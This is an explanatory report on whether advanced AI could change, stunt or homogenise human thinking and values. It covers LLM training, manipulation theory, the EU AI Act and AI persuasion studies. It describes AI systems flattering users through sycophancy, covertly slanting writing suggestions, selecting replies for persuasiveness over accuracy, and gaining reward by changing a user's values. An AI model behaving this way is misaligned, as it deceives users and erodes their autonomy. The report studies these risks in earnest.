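# Whether advanced AI could reshape human thought and agency or prevent them from forming

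## The concern and the ideas it rests on

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns to predict text. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and assistants that draft emails, summarise documents and answer homework questions. Earlier tools for thinking, such as writing, print, the calculator and the search engine, each changed what people bothered to remember or work out for themselves. An LLM can take over more of the thinking than any of these because, on almost any subject, it can suggest the aim, supply the reasons, write the argument and assess the result.

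The concern is that people who do much of their thinking with advanced AI will come to think differently, never learn some ways of thinking, or think more and more like one another. Some researchers add that this could go so far that humanity loses control of its own future.

### Three claims that people run together

That worry combines three claims. The change claim is that AI alters existing minds, so that people take on new beliefs or values, or lose an ability through lack of practice (deskilling). The formation claim is that AI keeps abilities, concepts, values or questions from developing in the first place. The homogenisation claim is that AI makes many minds more alike. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false, as the example of a student, Hanna, shows. She starts asking an AI assistant about her schoolwork at seven and still consults it at twenty-five.

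Suppose Hanna uses an AI assistant and still learns everything a good school would have taught her. She can plan an essay, check a proof and argue competently. At nineteen she believes that grown children should look after their ageing parents at home. She discusses this with the assistant most weeks, and by twenty-five she believes the opposite. Her classmates have similar conversations, but the assistant tends to agree with whatever each of them already leans towards, so some move one way and some the other. AI has changed Hanna's mind without stunting her development, and her class is, if anything, more divided than before.

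Or suppose the assistant never changes a view or weakens a skill that Hanna already has, but from the age of seven it outlines every essay before she starts. At twenty-five she has never structured an argument on her own, and she can't, because she never developed the ability. Her classmates rely on the assistant for other things (one never learns to estimate a sum, another never learns to persist with a difficult text), so their gaps differ and the class is no more uniform than their parents' class was.

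In a third version, everybody learns to write, reason and calculate as well as ever, and nobody gives up a view or a skill. But the assistant recommended the same dozen novels to every pupil who asked what to read, and gave the same analogy to every pupil who asked how inflation works. At twenty-five, their essays are more alike than their older cousins' essays were, though someone who examined Hanna alone would find nothing wrong.

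A critic could reply that this last version still includes the formation claim, since Hanna would otherwise have met other novels and had other thoughts. That's true, but every upbringing shuts out others, and a child from a fishing village doesn't grow up with a farmer's preoccupations. The formation claim is worth worrying about only if some ability or question is out of Hanna's reach, and not merely one she never happened to take up. The line between the two is blurry, and how worrying the claim is depends largely on where that line falls.

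Change and formation both happen in individuals. Researchers could test the claim that AI changes a person's thinking or agency by comparing Hanna at nineteen with Hanna at twenty-five. The claim that AI prevents an ability from forming is harder to test, because Hanna would never have had the ability. Researchers would have to compare children who grew up with the assistant to similar children who grew up without it, and the second group shrinks as assistants spread.

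Homogenisation, by contrast, is a fall in the variety of expressions, ideas or ways of reasoning across a population, so it can't happen to one person alone. Suppose five classmates rate their opinions on some question at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 8. If AI moves everybody up by one point, all five change their minds but the variance stays at 8. If it instead pulls everybody halfway to the middle, to 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the variance drops to 2, although the classmate at 5 hasn't moved. And if a younger class arrives at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, having never held any other opinion, its members are more alike than the older class were, though nobody has changed their mind. So an experiment in which a chatbot talks people out of a belief isn't evidence of homogenisation. Nor does a finding that essays have become more alike show that any of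 the writers lost the ability to write a different one.

Published work often moves between the claims without distinguishing them. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (2026), under the one heading of agency, moves within a few sentences from students who depend on AI for answers to the standardising of thought patterns. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) uses nearly the same passage and adds that agency came up in 43 of 49 student essays, mostly as an erosion of independent effort. One student wrote of no longer feeling the need to engage their brain, since AI would do the task faster and better. Such testimony about effort bears on the change claim and perhaps on the formation claim, but not on whether the 49 students think more alike than they used to.

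Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish more clearly between behavioural homogenisation, the erosion of autonomy through repeated delegation, and "implicit value transmission", in which users absorb values that a model carries from its training. But they are concerned with people who defer to a model where they used to exercise their own judgement, so their list doesn't clearly cover a child who never acquires that judgement.

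If one of these claims is true, it can make another more likely. If Hanna never learned to weigh an argument, the assistant will persuade her more easily, and if it persuades her whole class in the same direction, the students' views will become more alike. Each of these links is a separate causal claim that needs its own evidence.

### Agency, autonomy and formation

Agency means the capacity to form aims, reason about them and act on them with effect. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses a thinner definition, in which an agent is anything that can act on its environment to realise goals, given its beliefs about that environment. This suits the paper's subject, AI systems that gather and produce knowledge, but it leaves out where the goals come from, which matters a great deal when the agent is a person. If Hanna skilfully carries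 out a career plan that she accepted from the assistant without thinking about it, she is an agent in the thin sense, but she has not fully exercised agency in the fuller sense because she neither formed the aim nor reasoned about it. The paper also discusses epistemic agency, which is agency concerning knowledge, evidence and the forming of beliefs. A person exercises it in a narrow sense by questioning and revising her own beliefs, and in a broad sense by adding to what a community knows or changing how the community weighs evidence.

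Autonomy means governing oneself by reasons and values that are one's own. A person can have agency with little autonomy, or the reverse. A sect member may plan, argue and raise money very effectively for values that a recruiter planted in her, while a prisoner may live by values that are entirely his own but be able to act on few of them. Philosophers dispute what makes a value one's own, but many agree that manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, counts against a value being that person's own.

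Definitions of autonomy and agency vary across fields. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction, divides autonomy into a material part (real authority to decide, and the practical capacity to use it) and a perceived part (a sense of meaningful freedom). The material part is close to what agency means in this report. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026), which draws on a workshop, gives four complementary conceptions of agency instead of one definition. It also points out that AI can undermine agency but can also enhance it, by helping people do things that were too hard for them.

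Interviews and surveys mostly capture whether people feel they have agency, which can differ from whether they have it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) studied people who had made AI a large part of their daily lives. Many reported that they could do more than before, and one described the help with data analysis as a "bright light of relief". Many of the same people wondered whether their use of AI was weakening their ability to act in other areas. A participant in Singapore, who now took longer lunches and saw more of her friends and family, feared that AI might one day make it harder to improve herself. Both the reported gains and the worries could be accurate, but such reports don't measure what people can still do without AI.

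Formation is the process by which a person first acquires abilities, concepts, values and questions, rather than later changes them. Losses in formation are harder to notice than deskilling. A translator who has let her Portuguese slip remembers what she used to be able to do and knows roughly how to get it back, but Hanna, in the version where she never planned an essay, has no memory of planning one to compare with what she does now. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, collects studies in which children copied generated stories, asked for complete answers before attempting a task, and used voice assistants for homework. These studies show that children missed practice, but they don't establish that the children will lack the abilities as adults, and nobody has yet followed a generation from a childhood with LLM assistants into middle age.

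Adults also form new opinions. A voter who faces a new question in a referendum, for example, has no earlier opinion for an assistant to change. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who outsource forming their opinions to LLMs may end up with less coherent preferences and less capacity to reason independently. Opinions that never properly form and a capacity that fades are different problems and call for different remedies.

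Handing a mental task to something outside the mind, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, is not in itself a loss of agency or autonomy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a sensible test of delegation: whether it preserves people's capacity to deliberate and judge the outcome, and leaves them opportunities to develop the relevant skills. An accountant's use of a calculator easily passes this test but a six-year-old's may not, which is a reason to consider the user's age and stage of development before considering the tool.

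### How developers train an LLM

To train a language model, a developer gathers an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the tokens before it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage is called pre-training. After trillions of these predictions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text and has picked up facts, styles and opinions from its sources, with common ones better represented than rare ones. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes pre-training as learning from "human cultural traces" and warns that consolidated data sets may produce systems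 that reflect dominant languages and perspectives and marginalise others.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by preference training, which rewards the model for answers that people, or models of people, rate highly. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$ so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If A scores one point higher than B, raters prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the LLM to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. The score measures what raters like, which is not quite the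 same as what is true or good for the user. Raters often like agreement, so a model can learn to agree with or flatter people even when this makes its answers less accurate, a tendency called sycophancy. Because many people use the same model, a preference shared by the raters can influence the answers all of them get, although those answers still vary with each user's wording, history and settings.

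### How many people use these systems

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one person in seven worldwide. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead Adam Fry, reports that the number had risen from 1 billion in about two months. Fry also said that people first used ChatGPT mainly for help with writing and code, and now also use it for other topics, including finance and health. These counts are OpenAI's own, but in July the United Nations panel gave a compatible figure of more than a billion people using conversational AI each week.

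People are also starting to use AI systems that act without a prompt, so they no longer always decide when to ask for help. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously and, for instance, flag changes in a user's email or calendar that the user may have missed. By December these agents had reached the $20-a-month plan, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

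None of these figures measures how much thinking people hand over to AI, since a weekly user may just have wanted a recipe. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases where a person adopts an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation than they otherwise would have given it. They say the evidence can't yet show how widespread delegation in this sense is, because most studies record intentions, willingness or self-reported use. The 1.2 billion figure is best read as an upper bound on how many people one company's models could be influencing directly in a given week.

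### Who is worried, and what would make it a catastrophe

Researchers in different fields raise different versions of the concern. Cognitive scientists mostly study what happens to memory and reasoning when people offload them. Economists ask whether a society keeps producing knowledge once individuals can get answers without contributing any, and philosophers ask whether a value remains a person's own if an assistant strongly influenced it. AI safety researchers tend to look at whole societies. The second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists effects on human autonomy among its risks (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). Oxford CCAI's *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children* (2026) criticized the report for leaving significant gaps in the evidence on children,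 who are the people the formation claim is about.

Most of what these groups describe would be a social harm, perhaps a serious one, but not an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. To qualify, a change in how people think would have to be broad, deep and permanent. Many losses meet only some of these conditions. Few people now memorise long poems, which is a broad but shallow loss. A closed sect can damage its members' judgement deeply, but it is small, and outsiders can still see the damage. A dictatorship may cripple public reasoning across a whole country for decades and then fall.

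Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could meet all three conditions by displacing people from the economy, culture and the state until they can no longer influence any of them. They argue that people might stay comfortable for some time as this happened, so the absence of visible suffering would not rule it out. But their argument mainly concerns institutions that stop needing human participation, and people could lose influence over such institutions even if their thinking were unimpaired. The claims about thought and agency would have to add something to that argument, most plausibly an explanation of why people failed to notice or object.

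Permanence is probably the hardest condition to meet. To recover a lost skill, a society needs somebody to notice the loss, and it needs either people who still have the skill or records good enough to relearn it from. A failure of formation is more likely than deskilling to leave a society without people who can teach the skill, because a generation that never learned it can't pass it on. Homogenisation matters because if everyone has the same gaps, nobody can fill them. But AI use is very uneven. The United Nations panel found adoption in the global South lagging far behind the North, and several billion people don't use a chatbot in a given week, so for now there would be no shortage of teachers.

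## Manipulation: influence that bypasses a person's reasoning

Whether an influence reduces a person's autonomy depends on how it works, not on how much it changes her mind. Nobody would call it manipulation when a doctor overturns a patient's long-held belief by showing him a scan, but a salesman who shifts a customer's opinion only slightly may well have manipulated her. Experiments on AI persuasion measure the size of a change well but seldom measure how it came about, and philosophers disagree about what to look for.

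### What makes influence manipulative

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator steers a person's decision, usually by exploiting a weakness in how the person decides, and succeeds because the person doesn't notice. This explains why people feel used when they find out afterwards. The definition fits open manipulation less well. For example, a mother may complain on the phone that nobody visits her any more, and her son may visit even though he knows she is trying to make him feel guilty.

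Another view, with many variants, is that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. An image that flashes past too quickly to see would bypass it, and provoking someone into a rage before asking her to sign something would subvert it. But it is hard to say when influence has bypassed a person's reasoning. A speaker who frightens a family living on a flood plain may help them reason better, since they have good reason to be afraid, even though fear seems like a typical way to bypass reasoning.

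Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. Someone manipulates a person by trying to get her to do something while not caring whether the method shows her any reasons she has to do it. The manipulator uses whatever works, which needn't involve lying or hiding anything. By this definition a lot of advertising is manipulative, which some will count against the account and others in its favour. The account also seems to require an influencer that can care, and an LLM may not be able to. But the same test can apply to the developer, or to the procedure that selects the model's answers, by asking whether either favours answers that give people good reasons over answers that merely influence them.

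Three cases involving Hanna, now twenty-five, separate these accounts.

Suppose a voter talks to a chatbot run by the Yes campaign before a referendum on a new airport. It gives her a dozen true facts about jobs and fares and none about noise. If she knows who runs the chatbot, the influence is mostly in the open, although she can't see what the campaign left out. If the chatbot poses as a neutral guide, the influence is hidden. In both cases she reasons normally from a biased sample of the evidence. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission, but that is a different fault from bypassing reason. For Klenk, this is one-sided advocacy if the campaign chose the facts because they are real reasons to vote Yes, but manipulation if it chose them only because they tested best.

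Next, an assistant tells Hanna that her plan for a café is outstanding and that few people have her judgement, and she puts her savings into it. She can see the praise, so the influence is hidden only if she mistakes it for an honest assessment. The praise makes her more confident without giving her any evidence about the café, so it clearly bypasses her reasoning. If the flattery comes from preference training, the training rewarded what raters liked, whether or not the praise was deserved, which is the indifference Klenk describes.

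Finally, she writes to a newspaper about standardised tests, using a writing assistant whose suggestions always favour abolishing them. She doesn't notice the slant, so this is close to a textbook case of hidden influence. It is less clear whether the influence bypasses her reasoning, since she reads each suggestion and can refuse it, but she doesn't get to compare it with the sentence she would have written on her own. If the model picked up the slant from its training text and nobody planted it, then nobody was trying to influence her and Klenk's account doesn't apply. This is awkward for the account, because the effect on Hanna is the same as if somebody had planted the slant, and unplanned slants are probably far more common than planted ones.

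### What the European Union bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI. It covers only systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

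The ban probably doesn't cover the airport chatbot. Picking favourable facts is ordinary advocacy, and even if a court found the omissions deceptive, it would also have to find significant harm in a vote for an airport. The Act separately lists systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, which puts duties on their makers but doesn't ban the systems. The flattering assistant is closer to being banned, because Hanna made a decision and may lose her savings. The obstacle is the word "purposefully", since the developer never set out to flatter her. A lawyer could reply that a developer who knows about the flattery and leaves it in has adopted it.

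The slanted writing assistant is the most covert of the three and one of the hardest to prohibit under the ban. Hanna has changed her opinion about exams, but she hasn't made a harmful decision. The Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, allow for harm that accumulates over time, but they describe significant harm mainly as harm to health or financial interests. A regulator acting against years of small nudges to people's opinions would have to link the nudges to particular decisions and to that kind of harm. The ban therefore leaves out most influence on what people believe, and it does little about a slant that nobody intended.

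### How far chatbots move people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who were good at persuasion and stood to earn money from it. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, AI models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 moved people about 13 points towards the position they were arguing for. Every group of humans did worse:

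| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

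The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the policies themselves. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% in the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

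Most of the change in opinion didn't last. When the researchers went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared by the follow-up about four and a half months later.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, or ask them to guess, so the experiments can't show which participants knew they were talking to an AI. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

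The large experiments of 2025 had found similar effects with older models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 LLMs. The average version moved opinions by 9.4 points, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary, describes separate experiments on elections by Lin and colleagues. More than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Their preference moved by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained after a month. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect wasn't huge but was substantially bigger than he would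 expect from campaign advertisements.

According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. So a chatbot can persuade people without hiding that it is trying to, and these effects can't all be manipulation in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense.

### Whether the persuasion worked through reasoning

The AI's lead over the experts came largely from how fast it could write. It sent nearly 300 words almost instantly, while an elite debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable factual claims in an average conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across groups of human and AI persuaders, though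 there were only 13 groups.

Whether persuasion by volume is manipulative depends on why it works. More claims might give the listener more considerations to weigh, or make it more likely that she hears the one argument she cares about. In both cases the influence goes through her reasoning. But a long list of facts may also persuade her just because its length makes the case look strong. The 2026 experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Long, fast messages might also leave people less time to think of objections. However, opinions that people form with little thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effects shrank proportionally no more than the humans' did. This is modest evidence that participants were doing some thinking.

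There is also less evidence than many feared that AI exploits the weaknesses of particular people. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalising the AI's arguments, for instance by using the participant's own explanation of their view, increased their persuasive effect by only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* attributes the chatbots' influence more to accumulated factual claims than to psychological manipulation.

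That's fair if manipulation means hidden influence or bypassing reason, but too generous on Klenk's account. In one part of the 2025 study, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. The score didn't reflect whether the reply was true or gave the participant a good reason. With open-source models, this procedure made the chatbot 2.3 points more persuasive and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers also estimated that if a developer combined all the most persuasive settings, opinions would shift by about 16 points on average and nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

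The falsehoods don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This leaves some room for persuasion that is both powerful and honest, as in an earlier experiment. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 20% on average and was no higher two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

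These people changed their minds largely because somebody had answered their reasons with better evidence, so they seem to have little to complain about. A large effect is therefore not in itself a sign of manipulation, or of truth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this study and a newer paper by Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), as evidence that AI can move people in either direction. A listener who can't check a claim in the time she has isn't irrational to believe it, but she is relying on the speaker, and if the claim is false, her own reasoning will lead her to the wrong conclusion.

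### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In the experiments so far, someone was openly making a case, whereas people using a slanted writing assistant think they are just writing and don't expect an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant, built on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without it, and significantly more likely to say in a survey afterwards that they held the view it favoured.

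Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this to other subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024) and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for people with felony convictions, and their attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. That is equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale, but the result can't be safely compared directly with those of the chatbot experiments because their designs differ.

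Most participants didn't notice the bias. Telling them about it before or after the task didn't help. Williams-Ceci said in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because both kinds of warning had worked against misinformation in earlier research. Mor Naaman, another researcher on the team, called the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

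One possible explanation is that people persuade themselves. Someone who has just written a paragraph for one side tends to move towards it, and Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions had a stronger effect than simply giving people ready-made arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another explanation. It found that people who wrote with an opinionated assistant evaluated and elaborated on its ideas instead of searching their own memory for ideas. If so, the assistant can influence writers without refuting their reasons, because its suggestions arrive first and some of those reasons never come to mind.

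It is uncertain how long the effect lasts. The published abstracts describe attitude surveys that followed the writing task. Liu Xia's article *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (*Science and Technology Daily*, China, 2026) says the effect was still present weeks later. However, the article appears to merge the social media experiment with the later one on the death penalty, so this claim needs checking. In both studies the researchers created the slant on purpose, so the results don't show how often ordinary assistants lean consistently one way on such questions.

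### From strong persuasion to persuading anyone of anything

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. If that means persuading better than any human, AI has arguably achieved it in text conversations. The phrase can also suggest something much stronger, an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. A weather model can be better than every human forecaster and still be useless for a date three months away. To get from the weaker claim to the stronger one takes an argument along these lines:

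1. AI already persuades better than skilled people do.
2. Developers will keep making it more persuasive.
3. No belief is so firmly held that sufficiently good persuasion can't change it.
4. The changes last, or repeated conversations can renew them.
5. The persuader can reach nearly everybody, and no rival undoes its work.

The 2026 experiments support the first premise, but they tested only text conversations between strangers, with participants who had signed up for online studies. A friend, a family doctor or a politician might do better than the debaters.

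Developers will probably keep making AI more persuasive, but the measured gains are small compared with what the argument requires. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. The most persuasive model moved people by 11.8 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, reaching 50 points through scale alone would take about 24 more such increases, which is not feasible. Better training could raise persuasion faster, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, but nobody knows how far such gains go. The newer models in the 2026 experiments moved people by about 13 points, slightly more than the best model in the 2025 study, though the two studies used different issues and control groups.

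The premise that any belief will give way is the weakest. Lin and colleagues moved opinions of the presidential candidates, about whom nearly every American already had a view, by 2 or 3 points. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. Opinions seem to move most on subjects people have thought about least, and the ten policies in the 2026 experiments were ones the debaters expected to argue well. Even there, about half of the people who started out opposed didn't end up in favour. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can talk people out of their religion or their attachment to their children. A change of opinion also need not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which AI asked 14,779 UK adults to take steps such as signing a real petition or donating money.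 Discussing that work, Hackenburg and colleagues say that effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated. Packing a conversation with information did less to get people to act.

Fading is a strong reason to worry less about a single conversation, but it may not be for repeated conversations, whose effect depends on how the shifts add up. If each monthly conversation moves a person 13 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month, the shift levels off at $13/(1-0.4)$, or about 22 points. If instead each conversation leaves a permanent shift of 1.9 points, the amount that remained after five to ten months, and these shifts add up, 25 conversations would leave a total shift of nearly 48 points. No experiment has tested which scenario is closer to the truth, and finding out matters more than further measuring the effect of single conversations.

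Another objection concerns reach. Most people won't spend fifteen minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot unless somebody pays them to, and how often a message reaches people usually matters more than how persuasive it is. This objection is stronger for chatbots that campaigns use to win votes than for assistants that people already consult for their own purposes. A slanted suggestion in an email draft requires no extra attention from its reader, and the co-writing experiments found an effect even though no one had agreed to a debate.

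Having persuaders on both sides of a question offers real protection. If both sides of the airport referendum have equally good chatbots, their effects should roughly cancel out, as those of rival advertisers often do. Competition doesn't guarantee that the truth wins, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The protection also depends on both sides having access to the best models, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. On present evidence, such a company couldn't persuade almost anyone of almost anything, but it might be able to shift the views of a great many people by a few points on questions they hadn't thought much about. If it did so through a writing assistant, most of them wouldn't notice.

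## Changing what people value

The persuasion experiments mostly measured opinions about policies and candidates. Changing a person's values would affect more than changing an opinion, because people use their values to judge many things, including advice. If an assistant talks Hanna into supporting an airport, she can still use her old values to decide whether that was a mistake. But if it changes her values, she will judge that change by the new ones and probably approve of it.

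### When a changed value is still the person's own

In one version of Hanna's case, conversations with her assistant between the ages of nineteen and twenty-five reversed her belief that grown children should look after their ageing parents at home. Suppose she has thought the change over, likes the person she has become and would be annoyed with anyone who called her brainwashed. Philosophers disagree about whether her new value is her own.

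Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) argues that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection, however she came to have it. To endorse a desire is to have a desire about it, namely to want it to be what moves her. A reluctant addict wants the drug but wishes the craving didn't move him, while a willing addict is glad that it does. By this test Hanna's new value is her own. But whatever produced the value may also have produced the endorsement. If the same conversations changed both her view of elderly parents and her idea of what a good daughter is, she will endorse the new value however often she reflects.

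John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) looks at how the desire arose. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception and free of anything that stops her examining herself. Nobody can run this test on most values, because nobody recorded the upbringing that produced them. But an assistant often keeps transcripts, so somebody could show Hanna six years of them. If they show that the assistant gave her arguments about carers' health and lost income, and that she argued back, she probably wouldn't object. If they show that it replied warmly whenever she complained about her mother and curtly whenever she mentioned duty, she might be furious, or she might say that it was only being kind. In that last case, Christman's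 test depends on whether the warmth has impaired her reflection, and her own answer can't settle that.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a case in which endorsing one's values isn't enough for autonomy. Ann is a philosopher who works very long hours because, over many years, she came to value it. Her colleague Beth has other interests, so the dean hires brainwashers to give Beth values just like Ann's. Afterwards both women endorse their work with the same conviction. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in this and Beth isn't, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her own values, and left her with values she can't practically shed. Hanna differs from Beth in that she could argue with the assistant or stop using it, and the change took six years. But because the change happened in small steps, there may never have been a moment when she had anything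 to assess. Mele's account is also hard to apply to a child of seven, who has little capacity to assess values.

Another possibility is that Hanna has come to want less because she can get less. Jon Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox doesn't choose to change his mind, and doesn't notice what changes it. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from trying something and learning that one dislikes it. A rough check is whether the old preference would return if the option did.

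Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, a labourer in Kerala who carried bricks for less pay than men and didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum concludes that contentment is a poor guide to whether someone's life is going well. She instead judges people's lives against a list of central capabilities, such as bodily integrity, practical reason and affiliation with others.

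Suppose Hanna has also stopped wanting her friends' advice, because they are busy and sometimes blunt, while the assistant is always available. Elster would ask whether she would go back to her friends if they had more time. Nussbaum could say that she has lost something people need, whether or not she misses it. That judgment doesn't rely on Hanna's own approval of the change, which the assistant may have produced. But it lets somebody else decide what is good for her, which respect for autonomy was supposed to prevent.

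None of these accounts works in every case, but how someone came to hold a value seems to matter more when the influence comes from a system trained on approval. Such training rewards whatever leaves people satisfied, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### How a system can gain by changing its judge

Suppose a user values option A at 5 and option B at 3, and an assistant can provide either. Training rewards the assistant according to how much she values what she gets, so providing A brings a reward of 5. But if the assistant can first talk about B in a way that raises its value to her from 3 to 10, providing B brings a reward of 10. The user feels sure that she got the better option, because she now values B at 10 and A at 5. By her earlier standards, she got something worth 3 when she could have had something worth 5. This can happen without anyone intending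 it, since training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well.

Changing someone's values usually takes time, which affects whether the assistant earns more by doing it. Suppose the assistant must provide B in ten conversations, earning 3 points each time, before B's value rises to 10. After $T$ conversations, where $T$ is at least ten, it has earned $30+10(T-10)$ points, compared with $5T$ if it had always provided A. Changing the user's values earns more in total only from the fifteenth conversation onwards.

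The numbers alone can't show whether anything bad has happened. B might be a conspiracy channel, or it might be chamber music, which many people come to like only after hearing it a few times.

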